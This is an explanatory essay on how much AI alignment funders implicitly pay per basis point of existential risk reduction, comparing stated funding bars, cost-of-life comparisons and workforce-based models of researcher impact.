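# Do funders of AI alignment pay consistent prices for reducing risk?

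## What a price for risk reduction is and what a grant can reveal about it

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and regulation. Many funders of alignment research think advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A funder with that motive buys a small reduction in the probability of catastrophe with each grant, so it pays some price per unit of risk reduced, even if nobody on its staff has calculated that price. If two funders share the same beliefs and one pays ten times as much per unit as the other, moving money from the more expensive grants to the cheaper ones would reduce risk further at no extra cost.

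Most of the money comes from a handful of private foundations. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest, and it mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation Good Ventures. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from an online grants platform, projects that Coefficient will give about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from $409 million in 2025. It also projects $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. It lists about $100 million each for Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, $64 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and now also from Moskovitz, and $4 million for the Transformative AI Fund, successor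 to the Long-Term Future Fund. Governments also contribute; the UK AI Security Institute, for example, runs a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research. Several of these sums are targets or guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another.

### The formula

Prices for risk reduction are compared per basis point, an absolute change of 0.01 percentage points in the probability of existential catastrophe. Some authors prefer a smaller unit, the microdoom, which *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines as a one-in-a-million probability, so 100 microdooms make one basis point. The implicit price of a grant is its cost divided by the number of basis points of risk the funder expects it to remove.

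That expected removal is a product of three beliefs. Let r be the total probability of existential catastrophe, s the share of it that this kind of work addresses, and f the fraction of that share which the grant removes. The grant then lowers the probability by r × s × f, and if it costs C dollars,

price per basis point = C ÷ (10,000 × r × s × f).

A hypothetical funder makes a $10 million grant. The funder puts the risk at 10%, thinks alignment research addresses all of it (s = 1), and expects the grant to remove one ten-thousandth of it (f = 0.0001). The risk falls by 0.001 percentage points, or 0.1 basis points, so the price is $100 million per basis point. A second funder agrees about s and f but puts the risk at 1%. For that funder, the same grant removes 0.01 basis points, at a price of $1 billion per basis point. A lower s also raises the price. If either funder thought half the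 risk came from deliberate misuse, which the project does not address, s would be 0.5 and that funder's price would double.

The three beliefs cannot be worked out from the price alone, because they are multiplied together. A funder who puts the risk at 1% and f at one in a thousand also gets a price of $100 million per basis point, despite disagreeing with the first funder about both numbers.

Of the three, f is the hardest to estimate. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), a study by the forecaster Nuño Sempere for the charity evaluator SoGive, reviews the possible methods. Randomised trials are impossible because there is only one world to observe. An evaluator can instead trace the steps from grant to outcome and guess the chance of success at each, but Sempere warns that the result may not convince anyone else, and perhaps not even the evaluator. One of Sempere's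 own models works from the top down, dividing an assumed total effect of the whole AI safety community by that community's size, pay and years of work. The inputs are so uncertain that the highest price the model produces is nearly 700 times the lowest.

Funders who share a project can each take credit for the same risk reduction. Suppose that the $10 million project needs $5 million from each of two funders and would collapse without either. Each can correctly calculate that its own money makes the difference between a reduction of 0.1 basis points and none, at a price of $50 million per basis point, although together they pay $100 million per basis point. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they might have joined. Here it gives each funder half the credit, which restores the price of $100 million per basis point. As a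 rough substitute, Sempere suggests scaling an estimate down in proportion to the number of people or steps that the result needs. Shared funding is common. Coefficient Giving reported in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source, so a dollar from someone else can unlock roughly a dollar from Good Ventures.

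### Average price, marginal price and willingness to pay

A funder's grants differ in their price per basis point of risk reduction. Suppose a funder spends $100 million, and the first $50 million removes one basis point of risk while the second removes only a quarter of one. It pays $80 million per basis point on average, but $200 million per basis point for the second half of its spending. The marginal grant, the last one it makes before stopping, roughly indicates its funding bar, which is the least risk reduction per dollar it will accept. A higher bar therefore means a lower maximum price. Comparing this funder's average price with another funder's marginal price could easily suggest a disagreement that does not exist.

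Coefficient Giving said in 2025 that it could typically point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Such a donor would pay between a fifth and a half of what Good Ventures pays at its margin for the same reduction in risk. This comparison is only relative, so the amount either pays in dollars per basis point remains unknown.

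Willingness to pay is a separate quantity, the most a funder would give for a unit of risk reduction if nothing cheaper were available. Economists usually calculate it from the value of a statistical life, the amount a government counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the American figure of about $10 million to derive a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death, or $1,000 per person for each basis point. This number measures how much the reduction is worth to the people it protects, so it would stay the same even if a laboratory could supply the reduction for a few thousand dollars.

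Sempere uses headphones to show that something can be worth far more than a buyer should spend on it. A good pair was worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to Sempere in productivity and mental health, but excellent ones cost less than $500, so $500 is the sensible amount to spend. Sempere distinguishes three questions that people answer when they put a dollar value on averting existential risk. The first is what the lives at stake are worth. The second is what saving that many lives would cost through the best global health charities, at about $5,000 each, which helps a donor choose between global health and existential risk. The third is how cheaply the available money can buy a basis point of risk reduction, and only this helps a donor choose among projects that reduce existential risk. Sempere suspects that confusing these questions has inflated the valuation of many projects. Sempere calls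 the answer to the third question "willingness to pay", though it is closer to what other writers call a funding bar.

The same confusion arose in a 2021 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Linch Zhang's opening post, *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off ...?* (2021), asked how much money such people should be willing to give up to lower existential risk by one basis point, and it made the basis point the customary unit. One commenter observed that buyers usually pay a small fraction of what a thing is worth to them. Zhang replied with the textbook rule that one should keep spending until the next unit costs as much as it is worth. The two positions are compatible once we account for the funder's budget. A funder with money to spare would keep making grants until the most expensive one cost as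 much per basis point as the funder thought a basis point was worth. A funder whose money runs out earlier stops at a lower price. If its budget then doubles but the supply of good projects does not, the highest price it accepts will rise, even though it values a basis point the same as before.

A foundation can save money to spend in later years, so some funders judge each grant against their "last dollar", the least effective use they ever expect to make of their money.

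### Why a grant gives only a bound

Economists have long tried to infer values from public decisions, but a decision may reveal only a limit on the value. In 1987 Congress allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, and forty did so at once. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, examined 21 of them. Simply comparing speeds with deaths showed no link, because drivers slow down where a road is dangerous. The study used the change in the law to isolate the effect of speed, and found that the states gained about $1.5 million worth of travel time for each additional death. A state that accepted this trade must have valued the time more than the lives, so $1.5 million is an upper bound on the value of a statistical life in those states.

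A funder makes the opposite trade, giving up money for safety, so a grant puts a lower bound on the highest price it would pay. If it funds a project that it believes costs $100 million per basis point of risk reduction, its highest price is at least $100 million per basis point, but could be $1 billion. A refusal can provide the upper bound. If the same funder rejected another project because $300 million per basis point was too expensive, its highest price is between $100 million and $300 million.

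The inference from speed limits assumed that legislators knew what they were trading. Ashenfelter and Greenstone thought this plausible because the National Research Council had summarised the evidence on speeds and deaths in a widely circulated report. Grantmakers have no such report. Most projects aimed at the long-term future publish no estimate of their cost-effectiveness, according to SoGive's *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism?*, and an outside evaluator has no clearly reliable way to produce one. A programme officer may approve a grant on a general sense that the team is strong and the problem urgent, without estimating f. An outsider can still compute a price for that grant, but it will be based on the outsider's own beliefs.

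The bound is looser still when a grant has benefits besides reducing existential risk. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience covers the effect of AI on young people as well as the safety of models. Coefficient Giving intends its larger grants partly to prepare the field for donors who may arrive later. Attributing the whole cost of such grants to reducing existential risk makes the price look too high.

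Refusals are even weaker evidence, because a funder can turn down a project that would reduce risk cheaply. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving said that it expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", and that staff time is its main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that the foundation had already closed one call for proposals to free staff for the slower work of seeking out people to fill gaps in the field. People who would have applied to that call got nothing from it, however cheaply they could have reduced risk. Legal and reputational concerns can also rule out useful projects. Coefficient gives the example of some conservative policy groups that might do useful work but may be a poor fit for Good Ventures. Very small projects may also go unfunded because of the work of finding and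 assessing them. Zhang would in principle pay $100,000 for a thousandth of a basis point as readily as $100 million for a whole one, but doubted that such small opportunities often arise once that work is counted.

The public record consists almost entirely of costs. Manifund's database Trace, launched in August 2026, covered $3.5 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,900 grants by November. It draws on funders' own lists, tax filings and older databases, and Manifund fills gaps with guesses where a funder does not report. Even Coefficient Giving's public list omits its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The expected effect of a grant is hardly ever published. *GiveWell for AI safety*, an attempt to rate nonprofits in the field as GiveWell rates health charities, rested on about twenty hours of work and could not get through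 the more than fifty organisations. Outsiders often cannot even tell whether a project already has all the money it needs, according to *We're building grantmaking.ai*. If another donor would have stepped in, f is close to zero for this donor's money.

The few estimates that are published may be unrepresentative. Ashenfelter and Greenstone averaged all 21 of their state results and got $1.14 million per death. When they kept only the three that were statistically significant, as a journal might, the average rose to $2.31 million. A charity that has calculated its own price per basis point must also choose whether to publish it, and has a clearer stake in the result.

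### Units that differ without notice

Two prices "per 1% of risk" may refer to different reductions. A project that cuts a 10% risk "by 1%" could bring it down to 9%, which is 100 basis points, or to 9.9%, which is ten. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* values a 1% reduction by 2050 at $8.4 billion for AI, $21 billion for nuclear weapons and $170 million for natural hazards. Gaps that wide make sense if the 1% is relative to the size of each risk. Converting such a figure to basis points requires the paper's estimate of that risk. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses absolute units, but its models assume that the risk from AI exceeds 20%, so a funder who puts that risk at 1% should divide its results by at least twenty if the benefit scales with the risk.

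Estimates also differ in which outcomes they cover. Zhang counted any event that would permanently leave Earth-originating life with less than half the value it could have had. That could include a lasting global dictatorship, and it would include futures worse than extinction. An author who counts only extinction will report a higher price for the same grant. Suppose existential risk is 10%, extinction accounts for 4 of those 10 percentage points, and the grant reduces every part of the risk by the same proportion. A price of $100 million per basis point of existential risk is then $250 million per basis point of extinction risk.

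The period over which risk is reduced makes the largest difference to the price. A grant may lower the risk in one year, in this century, or over humanity's whole future. Sempere answered Zhang's question for both a one-off cut spread over a century and a cut repeated every year, and the lower bound for the yearly version was about 160 times as high.

How much a reduction in this century's risk lowers the total risk over all time depends on whether humanity would survive later dangers. Let q be the chance that humanity survives all of them, given that it survives this century. Reducing this century's risk by one basis point then reduces total risk by q basis points. If q is close to 1, because the danger is concentrated in the present, the two reductions are nearly equal. If a grant costs $100 million per basis point of this century's risk, it costs $200 million per basis point of total risk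 when q is one half, and $10 billion when q is 1%.

SoGive, building on an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad, worked through the case in which the danger never passes. Suppose that humanity could last another 8,000 centuries, with the same risk x in each. The chance of surviving them all is (1 − x) raised to the power 8,000. With x at one in six, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for the present century, that chance is practically nil. To raise it to 0.01%, or one basis point, x has to fall to about eleven in 10,000 and stay there, a cut of some 1,656 basis points in the risk of every century. SoGive divided the value of one basis point of total risk by 1,656 to get a value for one basis point per century, and labelled the mathematics uncertain. The division treats all 1,656 basis points as equally valuable, but almost all of the gain comes as x nears eleven in 10,000, and lowering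 x from one in six to one in twenty would still leave the chance of survival practically nil.

Most of the answers SoGive collected to Zhang's question seemed to be about risk in this century, though SoGive could not be sure.

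## Prices that funders and researchers have stated

Many of the explicit prices come from the discussion Zhang opened in November 2021. Zhang wanted a number that research groups such as Rethink Priorities, which compares causes for donors, could use to decide which dangers to study. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid this century at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. If reducing existential risk by one basis point is worth $100 million, removing the entire asteroid risk is worth $1 million, and a research group can drop the subject if every realistic project costs far more. Removing the risk from climate change, which Ord puts at one in 1,000, would justify spending up to $1 billion.

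### Answers to the 2021 question

Zhang assumed that the money would come from a well-funded foundation like Open Philanthropy. At about $100 million per basis point, Zhang was comfortable funding a project if the estimate behind it was solid. At about $300 million, Zhang leaned towards funding urgent projects but wanted more research before paying that much for anything that could wait. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned weakly against funding, though some research and seed money still seemed worthwhile because richer donors might arrive later and accept higher prices. Zhang opposed funding at prices far above $10 billion.

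Zhang said the numbers came from a project that people had once thought not worth funding but now thought was, despite little new evidence. Zhang started from that project's apparent price, then adjusted for being more optimistic than most grantmakers about both the project and future funding. Zhang declined to name the project, so nobody else can check the calculation. A friend of Zhang's had divided all the money available by all the remaining risk, allowed for the last projects funded being worse than average, and reached similar or slightly lower prices. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund also gave Zhang similar numbers in conversation.

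In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that the estimates were off-the-cuff and far from robust. By then Zhang saw more reasons to think the true cost of averting risk was above the estimates than below them, and worried that others would base large decisions on the figures. Zhang also thought that overspending on marginal projects does more damage than underspending, which is a reason to keep the limit strict even if the true cost is higher.

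Oliver Habryka, another grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, gave a "very rough gut estimate" of $1 billion per basis point, and probably more at the margin. Habryka thought the projects then being funded were definitely cheaper, but were unlikely to expand much at the same price. The figure seemed reasonable to Habryka because money was plentiful and other things were scarce.

Zach Stein-Perlman first estimated $50 million per basis point of risk reduction for well-directed spending on a mixture of alignment research, AI governance and movement-building. Stein-Perlman then considered whether it would be acceptable to take $100 million away from organisations working on the long-term future in exchange for one basis point, thought it clearly would not be, and halved the estimate to $25 million for well-directed spending and $50 million for the field's actual spending. Zhang shared some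 of this intuition, and felt much better about taking money from Open Philanthropy's reserves than from organisations already at work.

Simon Skade applied the same idea to a range of amounts. Skade supposed that the effective altruism movement had $50 billion and guessed how high existential risk over the next 100 years would be if it lost some of that money. The guesses were 10% with no loss, 10.13% after a loss of $2 billion, 10.35% after $5 billion, 10.8% after $10 billion, 12% after $20 billion and 17% after all $50 billion. The least useful $2 billion therefore reduces risk by 13 basis points, at $154 million per basis point, and Skade proposed funding everything cheaper than that. The other guesses imply lower prices for the more useful money: about $83 million per basis point between the losses of $10 billion and $20 billion, and $60 million for the most useful $30 billion. The average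 for the full $50 billion is $71 million per basis point, less than half the marginal price.

### Comparisons with the cost of saving a life

For a donor who cares only about people alive today, the cost of saving lives through global health charities limits how much is worth paying to reduce risk. A commenter called Khorton multiplied a population of 7 billion by 0.01% to get 700,000 lives, then multiplied that by the roughly $5,000 that the best health charities need to save one life. The result is $3.5 billion per basis point of risk. Above that price, the donor would save more lives by giving to health charities.

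William Kiely used the same comparison to estimate the actual cost of reducing extinction risk by one basis point. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours had said that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund were perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as grants for global health. GiveWell put the cost of saving a young child's life at $4,250. Kiely assumed that the fund does good only by preventing extinction within 100 years, that extinction would kill 8 billion people, and that each of those lives counts as much as a child's. On those assumptions, a one-basis-point reduction saves an expected 800,000 lives, which would cost $3.4 billion through health charities. Dividing by Todd's 10 and 100 gives a cost to the fund of $340 million or $34 million per basis point.

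Kiely called this a wrong method because it begins with the answer. The calculation converts Todd's opinion about cost-effectiveness into another unit without adding evidence about what the fund's grants do. The conversion may also be inaccurate, because Todd may have been counting the value of future generations, or of preventing disasters that kill many people but not everyone. Fewer basis points would then be enough to make the fund 10 to 100 times as good as global health, and each would cost more than Kiely's figures.

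Counting future people raises the limit greatly. Sempere's own answer in 2021 was that a basis point is worth 0.0001 × N × X ÷ d, where N is a constant future population, X is a sum per person and d is a yearly discount rate. The formula gives $70 billion for 7 billion people, $5,000 per person and a 5% rate, and $100 trillion for 10 billion people, $10,000 per person and a 0.01% rate. Sempere soon conceded that limits like these have no practical effect, because cheaper ways to reduce risk probably exist.

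Rethink Priorities made a more detailed comparison in 2023. It counted only people living over the next 120 to 180 years, and modelled twelve hypothetical projects costing $100 million each. Each project could have no effect or increase the risk. One had a 90% chance of having an effect and a 90% chance that any effect would be good, and success would reduce the risk by 0.5 to 5 basis points per billion dollars. Its expected reduction was 1.6 basis points per billion dollars, and it would save 188 years of healthy life per $1,000, compared with 19 for malaria nets from the Against Malaria Foundation.

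From such results, Rethink Priorities concluded that a project has to remove more than 1.5 basis points of existential risk per billion dollars, which means costing less than about $667 million per basis point, to be ten times as good as malaria nets. This threshold applies to a funder who maximises expected value, and would be different for one who is averse to having no effect or to making matters worse. In the same model, nets and existential risk projects are equally cost-effective at roughly $6 billion to $7 billion per basis point, a little under twice Khorton's $3.5 billion.

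Nets are easy to outperform if a funder also cares about animals. Campaigns to free hens from cages did about 59 times as much good per dollar as nets, under weights close to Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much animals can suffer. To match those campaigns, a project would need to cost roughly $100 million per basis point, which is the price Zhang was comfortable with.

These limits rise if catastrophe is close. A commenter on *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism?* observed that saving a life normally adds about 40 years, but only five if extinction comes in five years. Health charities would then do an eighth as much good per dollar. By Khorton's reasoning, the most a donor should pay to reduce risk by a basis point would rise from $3.5 billion to $28 billion. The same commenter thought that work on slowing down AI could cost as little as $1 million per basis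 point.

### Open Philanthropy's "last dollar"

The largest figure connected with a funder is $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, gave it in January 2021 in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. It came from research into the value of the foundation's last dollar, which Open Philanthropy would use to decide what to fund each year and what to save.

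For global health, the foundation's obvious floor was GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people and could absorb almost any sum without becoming much less effective. Cotra looked for an equivalent for donors who prioritize the long-term future. AI was a poor candidate because the field was small and might not have enough to spend the money on. Biology is expensive, so Cotra chose research to speed up the response to new pathogens, such as vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses, tools to detect outbreaks on the spot, and stockpiles.

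The estimate assumes that humanity will eventually develop a rapid response and that money only brings the date forward. Funding that brings it from 2041 to 2040 would therefore remove part of one year's existential risk from pathogens. If that risk is one basis point a year and a rapid response removes half of it, bringing the date forward by a year reduces existential risk by half a basis point. At Cotra's price, that reduction would cost $10 billion.

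Cotra intended the result to be conservative. In practice the foundation would spread its money over several areas, and it believed at the time that work on AI risk was more cost-effective. The exercise was meant to show that the long-term programme could spend a very large budget on something reasonable. Because the estimate is pessimistic about how much good the last dollar does, it gives a high price for reducing risk. A basis point of risk reduction should therefore cost less than $20 billion at the margin, and less still through AI safety grants.

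Zhang first took the figure to be Open Philanthropy's funding bar and was confused, because projects that funders were narrowly rejecting seemed far cheaper. Another commenter pointed out that the figure was for pathogens and was a lower bound on effectiveness. That commenter thought $20 billion was still far better value than GiveWell's charities, but Zhang showed that this depends on how much one values future people. Divided among the 8 billion people alive today, $200 trillion is $25,000 per life, about five times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets.

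Cotra had also just begun an estimate centred on AI, based on ten hypothetical kinds of work that could each absorb a tenth of the money. Cotra intended it as a best guess rather than a conservative floor. It would have been much closer to a price for alignment, but Cotra gave no figure for it in the interview.

### Later figures

SoGive listed the 2021 answers with a low, middle and high value for each person, and proposed the median of the middle values, $1 billion (about £750 million) per basis point, as a tentative standard for charities. The list mixed estimates of cost with estimates of value. Stein-Perlman's $25 million is a guess at what a basis point costs, while Sempere's figures, in the billions and trillions, are estimates of what it is worth. The median therefore depends on how many people answered each question.

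Rethink Priorities has used its own threshold, a rough median of $500 million per basis point. Marie Buhl, a researcher there, applied it to a pilot project for expanding food production quickly in a nuclear winter. Buhl estimated that the project would cost about $260 million per basis point, which is under the threshold, but the 70% confidence interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The organisation's tool for comparing causes includes a default project that lowers existential risk by 0.6% for $8 billion to $20 billion. Sempere converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, but the arithmetic is wrong. An absolute reduction of 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the price is between $133 million and $333 million per basis point.

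Vasco Grilo, an analyst who has collected many of these figures, reported a median bar of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ of existential risk per dollar, or $461 million per basis point, in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective* (2024). Grilo quotes it to criticise a common argument that each dollar saves about 10³⁹ lives, a figure obtained by multiplying the bar by a possible future population of about 10⁵². In *Social impact of the donations of the 10 richest people*, Grilo assumed that the effective altruism movement's spending on the long-term future and on catastrophes removes 3.95 basis points per billion dollars, or $253 million per basis point. That is an average price, so it should be lower than the bar.

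*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, posted on the Forum in July 2026, gives thresholds that Sempere set a few years earlier. For the lower one, Sempere assumed that funders had $3 billion to $15 billion and faced a total risk of 7% to 30%. Sempere reasoned that spending all the money to remove all the risk would be a good outcome, so funders should be willing to pay at least the average price of doing that, about $5.4 million per basis point. Sempere would enthusiastically fund anything cheaper. This threshold rises with the money available, and would be $30 million per basis point with Skade's $50 billion and a risk of one in six.

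For the upper threshold, Sempere imagined the largest effort humanity could plausibly make against a threat like misaligned AI. Between 10 million and 100 million people would work for 5 to 50 years at $20,000 to $200,000 a year and reduce the risk from 100% to zero, at an average cost of around $3 billion per basis point. Sempere would reject any project more expensive than this, because at a higher price even all of humanity's effort could not solve the problem. The argument is weaker for a small donor, who never has to solve the whole problem and may value the future more than humanity as a whole does. The two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 500, so most of the other stated prices fall between them.

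A newer price comes from Impact List, a website launched in 2026 that ranks wealthy philanthropists by the expected effect of their donations. According to *Introducing Impact List*, the site divides donations into 28 causes and gives each a cost per life saved. Its default assumptions make existential risk from AI the most cost-effective cause, according to the LessWrong version of *Introducing Impact List*. In a discussion with the site's creator, a researcher from ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, quoted the site's cost for AI safety as $1.2 million per microdoom, or $120 million per basis point. The site uses language models to help weigh evidence, and the creator revises its numbers in response to comments.

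The ALLFED researcher compared this with papers the group had produced around 2021. Those papers estimated that, once $3 billion had been spent on AI safety, further risk reduction would cost a median of $2.5 million per microdoom, or $250 million per basis point. ALLFED was not neutral, because it was arguing that preparing food supplies would be even cheaper. The researcher also expected total spending on AI safety to go far beyond $3 billion, in which case the estimate would not apply to additional spending.

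### The figures side by side

"Converted" marks a price whose author used another unit. None of the figures is adjusted for inflation.

| Author | Date | What the figure measures | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, Open Philanthropy | January 2021 | Conservative floor for the last dollar, from pathogen research | $20 billion (converted) |
| Zhang | 2021 | Funding bar, by intuition | $100 million; $300 million if urgent; leaned against $1 billion |
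| Habryka, Long-Term Future Fund | 2021 question | Marginal price, by intuition | $1 billion or more |
| Stein-Perlman | 2021 question | Cost at which a trade either way is unattractive | $25 million to $50 million |
| Skade | 2021 question | Marginal cost, from guessed losses | $154 million |
| Kiely | 2021 question | Todd's view of the Long-Term Future Fund in another unit | $34 million to $340 million |
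| Khorton | 2021 question | Value of present lives at health charities' prices | $3.5 billion |
| Sempere | 2021 question | Value including future people | $70 billion to $100 trillion |
| ALLFED | About 2021 | Cost of the three-billionth dollar on AI safety | $250 million (converted) |
| SoGive | 2022 or later | Tentative threshold, median of others' answers | £750 million, about $1 billion |
| Rethink Priorities | 2023 | Point at which a project is ten times as good as malaria nets | $667 million (converted) |
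| Rethink Priorities | Undated | Rough median funding bar | $500 million |
| Rethink Priorities | Undated | Default project in its comparison tool | $133 million to $333 million (converted) |
| Grilo | 2024 | Median of collected funding bars | $461 million (converted) |
| Grilo | Undated | Cost of the effective altruism movement's spending | $253 million (converted) |
| Sempere | Published 2026, written earlier | Fund below the lower price, reject above the higher | $5.4 million; $3 billion |
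| Impact List | 2026 | Cost of AI safety work | $120 million (converted) |

Most of the funding bars lie between $100 million and $1 billion, but some were derived from others, as Zhang had feared would happen. SoGive took its standard from the replies to Zhang, and Grilo's median summarises bars that other people had proposed. Sempere also mentions unpublished estimates by Thomas Kwa that work backwards from Zhang's answer.

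The low prices conflict with Rethink Priorities' view of what is possible. It judged its three most optimistic imaginary projects implausible, and the least effective of these would remove risk at about $18 million per basis point (55 basis points per billion dollars). A project that met Sempere's lower threshold would have to cost less than a third as much. The $1 million suggested for slowing down AI is lower than even the most effective project's price of about $1.8 million per basis point.

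Few of the figures are specific to AI. Impact List and ALLFED give a cost for AI safety, and Stein-Perlman had a mixture of AI projects in mind, but most of the others cover existential risk of every kind. Only Cotra and Habryka worked for a funder, and neither was announcing a policy. No large funder appears to have published a price per basis point for its AI grants in 2025 or 2026. A commenter on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025) suggests that Open Philanthropy and Longview don't publish their analyses because they can show them to their own donors, will receive money either way, and would only expose themselves to criticism by publishing.

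## Prices calculated from what researchers and compute produce

Most of the stated prices are based on an overall impression of what money can achieve. Alignment grants mainly pay for researchers and computing power, so a model that links these inputs to the probability of catastrophe could convert any grant's budget into a price per basis point. Several people have built such models, but each relies on a guess about how much risk a given amount of research removes, and the price depends heavily on that guess.

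### The microdooms model

The post that defined the microdoom offers three short models, which its author calls extremely naive. In the simplest, the AI safety workforce grows from 350 to 10,000, this growth lowers existential risk by ten percentage points, and every new worker contributes equally. Ten percentage points are 100,000 microdooms, so each of the 9,650 new careers averts about 10.

If a career costs $1 million, each $1 million removes a tenth of a basis point of risk, so the price is about $10 million per basis point. The $1 million figure is only illustrative, but it would cover twelve and a half years at $80,000, which is roughly what the Long-Term Future Fund pays for a year of a researcher's time, according to Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research.

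Another of the models has diminishing returns, so that each doubling of the workforce lowers the risk by the same amount. It also uses different totals: an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with having no workers at all. The post describes the curve in words, but its result fits this formula for n workers:

reduction = 20 points × ln(n + 1) ÷ ln(100,001).

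The 351st worker averts 49 microdooms, which makes the price about $2 million per basis point. Diminishing returns make the next career more valuable because they concentrate the benefit in the early workers, and with 350 people the field is still near the start of the curve. If the same kind of curve removed ten points between 350 and 10,000 workers, as in the simplest model, the next career would avert 85 microdooms.

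The field has grown since then and had about 1,100 people in September 2025, according to one count. At that size, the formula gives 16 microdooms per added career, or $6.3 million per basis point.

These prices are far below most stated funding bars, which range from $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, mainly because the post assumes, without giving evidence, a total risk reduction of ten percentage points. In the simplest model, $9.65 billion spent on careers removes 1,000 basis points. At $100 million per basis point, the same money would remove about 97, or slightly less than one percentage point. The price also depends on what a career costs. Holton and Yagudin put pay at OpenAI and Anthropic at up to $1 million a year including equity, and ten years of that would also raise the price to about $100 million per basis point, though nonprofits pay far less.

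A funding bar can also be well above the next project's cost per unit of risk reduction. On the diminishing-returns curve, the field would have to reach about 17,000 workers before another $1 million career averted only one microdoom, a price of $100 million per basis point. A funder who believed the model and was willing to pay that price would therefore want to fund many thousands more researchers.

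### Average and marginal effects

The third model allows for differences in talent by assuming that 10% of workers produce 90% of the impact. It also assumes that the 350 existing workers have lowered the risk by ten percentage points. The mean worker then averts 286 microdooms and the median worker 31. At $1 million per career, the price per basis point is $350,000 using the mean worker and $3.2 million using the median.

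The mean is 100,000 microdooms divided by 350 people, and a funder who used it to value a new hire would probably be too optimistic. On the diminishing-returns curve, the first 350 workers avert an average of 291 microdooms each, but the next one averts only 49, so using the average would make the price of averting a microdoom look about six times too low.

A commenter raised this objection in 2022 to a table of the expected impact of careers in AI safety. The table divided a 10% chance that alignment researchers would avert a disaster by the expected number of researchers. The commenter argued that 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of 1,000, and suggested that each doubling of cumulative effort might reduce the risk by 5% to 10% of its current level. Another commenter doubted that anyone could plot how risk falls as effort grows. A brilliant researcher might fail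 alone but succeed with a whole organisation, in which case extra people would reduce the risk by more than the calculated average.

### A calculator based on doublings

A career calculator published in 2026 by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania uses the low end of that range, 5% per doubling. The student admits that nobody has measured this number. The calculator converts the effect of a career into an equivalent donation to GiveWell's charities, but its inputs also give a reduction in risk:

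reduction = r × 5% × log₂(1 + q ÷ Q) × c.

Here r is the probability of an AI catastrophe, q is the research one person adds, Q is the field's total research and c is the chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job. By default, a student who graduates in 2029 has 3.6 years to work before artificial general intelligence arrives, after which the calculator assumes that safety careers no longer matter. Junior researchers produce less than average, so those years count as 1.7. Q is about 15,000 researcher-years, and c is 30%.

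With r at 0.75%, the career averts 0.018 microdooms. At $80,000 a year it costs $288,000, so the price is about $1.6 billion per basis point. The calculator's published result is equivalent to donating $13.6 million to GiveWell's charities. That implies a risk reduction 1.5 to 2 times as large as these inputs produce, so the price could be nearer $1 billion.

The 0.75% was a mistake. The student had attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but a member pointed out in May 2026 that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The correction lowers the price from $1.6 billion to $47 million. The calculator also cites a forecasting tournament in which people with strong forecasting records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and domain experts put it at 3%. Those estimates give prices of $3.1 billion and $390 million.

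With the risk at 25%, doubling research removes 1.25 percentage points. In the microdooms model with diminishing returns, doubling it removes 1.2 points. The two models therefore give almost the same benefit from more research, yet their prices are $47 million and $2 million. The lower productivity of junior researchers accounts for a factor of about 2, and the chance that someone else would have taken the job accounts for a factor of 3.3. The size of the field accounts for another factor of 3.3, since 350 careers of twelve and a half years add up to only 4,375 researcher-years. Together these explain the whole gap, so funders could agree on how difficult alignment is and still calculate very different prices.

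### Safety work that raises risk

These models all assume that safety work reduces risk. A commenter on the calculator believes much past safety research did harm, because it made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development. Concern about safety also contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, who thinks most work touching on policy has a high chance of doing harm. He includes alignment research in this, because how tractable the problem looks will influence policymakers.

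The calculator's author suggested accounting for the possibility that research increases the risk by assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of research cuts the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected cut is then 8%, and the price per basis point of risk reduction rises by a quarter. If the chance of harm were 40%, the price would be five times as high as with no chance of harm. At 50%, the expected cut would be zero, so no amount of spending would lower the expected risk.

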